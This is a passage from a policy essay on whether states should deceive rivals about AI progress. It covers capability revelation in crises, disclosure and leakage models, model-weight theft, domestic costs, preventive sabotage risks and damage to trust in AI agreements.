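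### Revealing a capability in a crisis

All of this assumes that a state can choose its moment in peacetime. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for CSIS, asks when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. The model has an aggressor and a defender, neither of which knows the other's full strength, and it produces three situations in which revealing makes sense:

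- A much stronger state can reveal a capability as a substitute for military pressure. The weaker state then realises how badly it would do in a war and backs down.
- A state facing a reckless rival of similar strength can reveal a capability to reduce the risk of war. The aim is to make the rival reconsider a gamble and give both sides time to negotiate.
- A state whose forces have performed badly in another conflict can reveal a capability to compensate. Jensen expects Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States for this reason.

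In each case the revelation has to reach the rival's leaders and change their estimate of the military balance. Jensen therefore wants diplomacy and other messages to accompany it, and thinks the United States would need to understand politics in Beijing much better to use the method against China.

Long is more doubtful about revealing capabilities in a crisis. A rival that backs down without giving up anything permanent can fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen also treats the revelation as a way to buy time, so their disagreement is about how much that time is worth.

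A crisis is a poor time to use deception to influence a rival's research spending. A government can recall a fleet within days but needs months to change a research programme, and by then the crisis may be over. A bluff about AI would also be more dangerous than in peacetime, because a rival that saw through it might attack, knowing that the bluffing country was weaker than it claimed.

Knowing about the third situation helps the target of a deception more than the deceiver. If states show off new technology partly to make up for recent failures, Country B should be more sceptical of a dramatic AI announcement from a country whose latest models have disappointed, though the announcement could still be true.

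### When an announcement teaches the competitor

*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) models the conflict between discouraging a competitor and teaching it. Two firms sell the same product. One of them may have found a cheaper way to make it, and can either prove this to the other or say nothing. Proof leads the competitor to produce less, because it expects to face a more efficient firm. But proof also lets the competitor copy part of the method, which leads it to produce more.

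Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units the two firms sell. The old method costs $40 a unit and the new one costs $20. An innovator that keeps quiet, and whose competitor concludes that it still uses the old method, earns $900. If it announces the new method, its profit depends on how much of the $20 saving the competitor can copy:

| Share of the saving the competitor copies | Innovator's profit after announcing |
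|---|---|
| None | $1,111 |
| A quarter | $1,003 |
| Half | $900 |
| Three quarters | $803 |
| All | $711 |

If the competitor can copy more than half of a discovery, the innovator always does better to keep quiet. The threshold below which the innovator always announces depends on how likely the competitor thought a discovery was beforehand. If it thought the chance was 20 percent, the threshold is 40 percent. Between 40 and 50 percent, either policy can be stable, because silence is less damaging when the competitor expects successful firms to be silent too.

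Jansen also finds that a firm choosing its policy before it knows its own results would choose secrecy more often. If a firm announces its good results, rivals can take its silence as a sign of bad ones. A state that wants to hide its failures must therefore keep some successes secret too. If Country A publicised every success but said nothing about simulated worlds, Country B could conclude that the simulated worlds had failed.

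A competitor can probably copy a large share of a software method but only a small share of an advantage that depends on scarce chips. A state with a real and easily copied breakthrough would then tend to keep quiet, so Country B should be suspicious if Country A loudly announces one. This reasoning applies less to companies, which often have to reveal a new ability to sell it.

In Jansen's model, firms can hide the truth but cannot lie, and a competitor is discouraged because it has seen proof. Country A can't prove a fake breakthrough, so it couldn't discourage a rival this way. Faking one would avoid leakage, because a method that doesn't exist can't teach a rival anything, but the leakage would return if Country A replaced proof with feed material (true information passed to the rival to make the deception credible).

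### How much leakage cancels a diversion

The earlier example of a $100 billion budget and two research routes gives a rough limit on how useful leaked information can be before it cancels the effect of deception. Deception cut Country B's spending on the real route from $70 billion to $50 billion. If true information leaked along with the deception and made each dollar go about 40 percent further, that $50 billion would achieve as much as the original $70 billion.

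| Increase in what each dollar achieves | Country B's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 41% | 50%, as before the deception |
| 60% | 55% |

Country B keeps dividing its money evenly in this table because it thinks both routes are equally likely to work. Leakage and alarm also reinforce each other. If the leak makes money go 19 percent further and alarm raises the budget by 19 percent, together they are enough to cancel the diversion. With a $300 billion budget, a leak that makes money go 13.5 percent further would be enough by itself.

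Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, four months of progress makes compute go 41 percent further, a gain that would be large in many industries but is not in AI. Compute is only part of a research budget, so a 41 percent gain across the whole budget would take longer. Even so, a deceiver that accidentally leaked six months of improvements in methods could easily end up helping its rival.

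### Theft of weights and methods

A rival may also steal from the deceiver. The most valuable targets are a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone with enough chips run it) and algorithmic secrets, the methods developers use to train better models. A thief who takes the weights gets one finished model, but can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards.

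Public evidence of such theft is patchy. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury later convicted him. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

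None of these cases shows a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading closed model. A successful theft might never become public, and a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation without stealing any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's model weights, including bribing staff and breaking into its computers, but the list does not show how often anyone has tried them.

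Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in simulated AI races, according to the three lead facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Their summary gives no count of thefts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game, held between 2020 and 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in all. The players were not spies and had little to lose, so the games are better evidence of what people consider an obvious move than of how often states steal.

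A false claim could itself encourage theft. If Country B believed that simulated worlds had produced a breakthrough, it would send spies and hackers to find out how. They might find Country A's good methods on the same computers. They might also find messages in which Country A's researchers complained that the simulated worlds were useless. One break-in would then cause both leakage and exposure.

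### Fooling one's own side

Country A would also have to decide whom to tell at home. In Operation Shocker, a committee could review each secret before a double agent passed it on, and no American investor ever saw the documents. But a public claim about AI would mislead people at home as well as the rival, just as the Homing Overlay Experiment risked misleading Congress.

Secrecy makes legislators suspicious even without deception. Mahnken recounts that some members of Congress thought the Pentagon was using secrecy to protect the B-2 from scrutiny. The Air Force responded in June 1986 by publishing a fact sheet with the programme's total cost. A legislature that discovered it had funded a sham might refuse later requests, even for real programmes.

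Officials can mislead one another too. Green and Long explain that the United States keeps its most sensitive programmes in separate compartments and that very few people have access to all of them. Participants in war games sometimes have to trust that a capability exists and will work without learning what it is. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". If one of them were a bluff, most planners would not know and might make plans that depended on it.

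A state that used a listed AI company to spread a false claim would expose the company to lawsuits from its shareholders. Jansen mentions that shareholders sued Apple for securities fraud after it announced its Lisa computer and Twiggy disk drive and then delivered them very late. Apple settled. In a lawsuit over a false AI claim, the evidence that came out in court could reveal the deception.

The harm to Country A's own research could be worse. If its private laboratories had the same budget and beliefs as Country B, the claim would reduce their chance of success by the same 11 percentage points. Country A could warn them privately, but each warning would create another possible leak. If it told 20 laboratories and each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 64 percent. A method that only the state could afford to try would be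 safer, since Country A's companies would be less tempted to copy it.

### Less care for safety

If a false alarm leads Country B to take more risks, as the models and experiments on AI races suggest it could, an accident there could also harm Country A. The simulation games add some informal evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players representing companies emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally once a race had begun.

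Even a small increase in the risk of an accident could outweigh all the other costs and benefits of deception. In the example at the start, Country A expected to gain $0.5 billion. If its deception raised by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost it $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so Country A could not be confident that it had gained anything.

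The danger depends on what Country A claims. A false report that it was months from superintelligence might persuade Country B to skip tests it would otherwise have run, while one about a cheaper way to train chess programs would hardly frighten anyone. This is a problem for a deceiver because the claims most likely to shift large budgets are also the most frightening.

### When a claimed lead invites sabotage or attack

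A frightened rival might also try to stop Country A rather than catch up. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarises an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a state's progress towards superintelligence could tempt rivals to attack before it succeeds. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes possible responses, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think states can use it to deter one another from trying to dominate.

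Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a related conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race tend to assume, then racing to build it could start a war between great powers. They add that racing would increase the danger of losing control of the AI. In their view, states would do better to cooperate if each could trust the others not to race.

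In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the danger depends on what a rival believes, so a country could provoke an attack over a capability it will never have. They identify three things a rival might doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

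Suppose Country B gives the first a 30 percent chance, the second a 30 percent chance if the first is true, and the third a 50 percent chance if both are true. It then estimates a 4.5 percent chance of a threat to its survival. If Country A's false signal raises the second figure to 80 percent, this estimate rises to 12 percent. Whether this is enough to provoke an attack depends on how Country B weighs the threat against the risk of war, including nuclear war.

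An attack still seems unlikely, though Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider preventive conflict most likely and Burdette and colleagues among those who consider it least likely. Lonergan doubts that states can easily deter the development of superintelligence, because they can't say exactly what it would look like or recognise when a rival is about to build it. The same uncertainty could make a government reluctant to bomb a data centre. Sabotage is easier to deny and carries less risk of war, so it seems the more likely response.

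In the simulation games, players divided into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying very powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about direct military conflict after years of running the games. But players are probably bolder than real leaders, because no one dies when they start a war.

A company could create this danger without its government's involvement. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. A company that exaggerated its progress to attract investors might therefore make its country look more threatening.

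### Promises that a rival no longer believes

A state may later want to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One way is to "tie its hands" with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. They note that such promises are more believable from a state with a reputation for restraint. Being caught lying would damage that reputation, even if the lie was about research methods rather than intentions.

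Promises about powerful AI are difficult to believe even from an honest state, because the gains from using overwhelming power might outweigh any embarrassment at breaking a promise. Future leaders also might not feel bound by it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals with such power. A state that had lost its reputation would have to rely more on these measures, which are likely to be more expensive than a promise and may require technology that doesn't exist yet.

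A state caught deceiving a rival would also have trouble with agreements. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Suppose Country A used such a channel to warn that a training method had produced a dangerous model and that Country B should stop using it. If Country B had recently caught Country A promoting a dead end, it might ignore a genuine warning because it suspected another attempt to steer its research, this time away from something that worked.

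Even a deception that nobody has exposed can make an arms control agreement harder to verify. If the two countries agreed to limit large training runs, inspectors might want to see the data centre where Country A runs its sham programme. Country A would have to refuse, which would look like cheating, or let them in and risk exposure. It could close the programme first, but Country B might assume that Country A had moved it to a secret site.

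The simulation games suggest that trust would be scarce anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. They also came to think that a good outcome often depended on an agreement that each state would keep its autonomy. A reputation for lying would do the most harm to an agreement like that, because it depends on promises about future behaviour.

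### Does ambiguity deter?

A defender of deception could reply that a rival's uncertainty makes everyone safer. Mahnken argues that hinting at a capability that may not exist can undermine an enemy's confidence and discourage it from attacking. Jensen describes a 1987 RAND proposal for exploiting Soviet fears of American technology by deliberately revealing capabilities. Lonergan reports Edward Geist's view that AI may be most useful for deception. If AI created more confusion on the battlefield, no country could be sure of destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and nuclear deterrence would survive.

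Peacetime navies have benefited from such uncertainty. Holmes, drawing on the strategist Edward Luttwak, explains that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, where everyone could see them, while American ships stored their missiles inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable. Holmes thinks China now gets a similar benefit from its new destroyers, because outsiders can't tell how well they would fight.

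These are good arguments for being vague, but weaker ones for lying. A state that declines to describe its best model reveals little and tells no lie that a rival could expose. Being vague about AI is easy because developers already keep their models and training data secret, and even their engineers can't fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Lonergan considers this opacity a problem for deterrence because it also makes real strength hard to demonstrate.

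Vagueness is much less useful for diverting research money, because it tends to confuse a rival rather than lead it towards simulated worlds.

The effect of deception also depends on what the rival is unsure about. Country B has a reason to wait if it doesn't know whether an attack on Country A would succeed, but it may have a reason to attack now if it doesn't know whether Country A is about to become unbeatable. Exaggerating progress in AI could create both kinds of doubt, and Country A could not choose which one Country B's leaders would act on.
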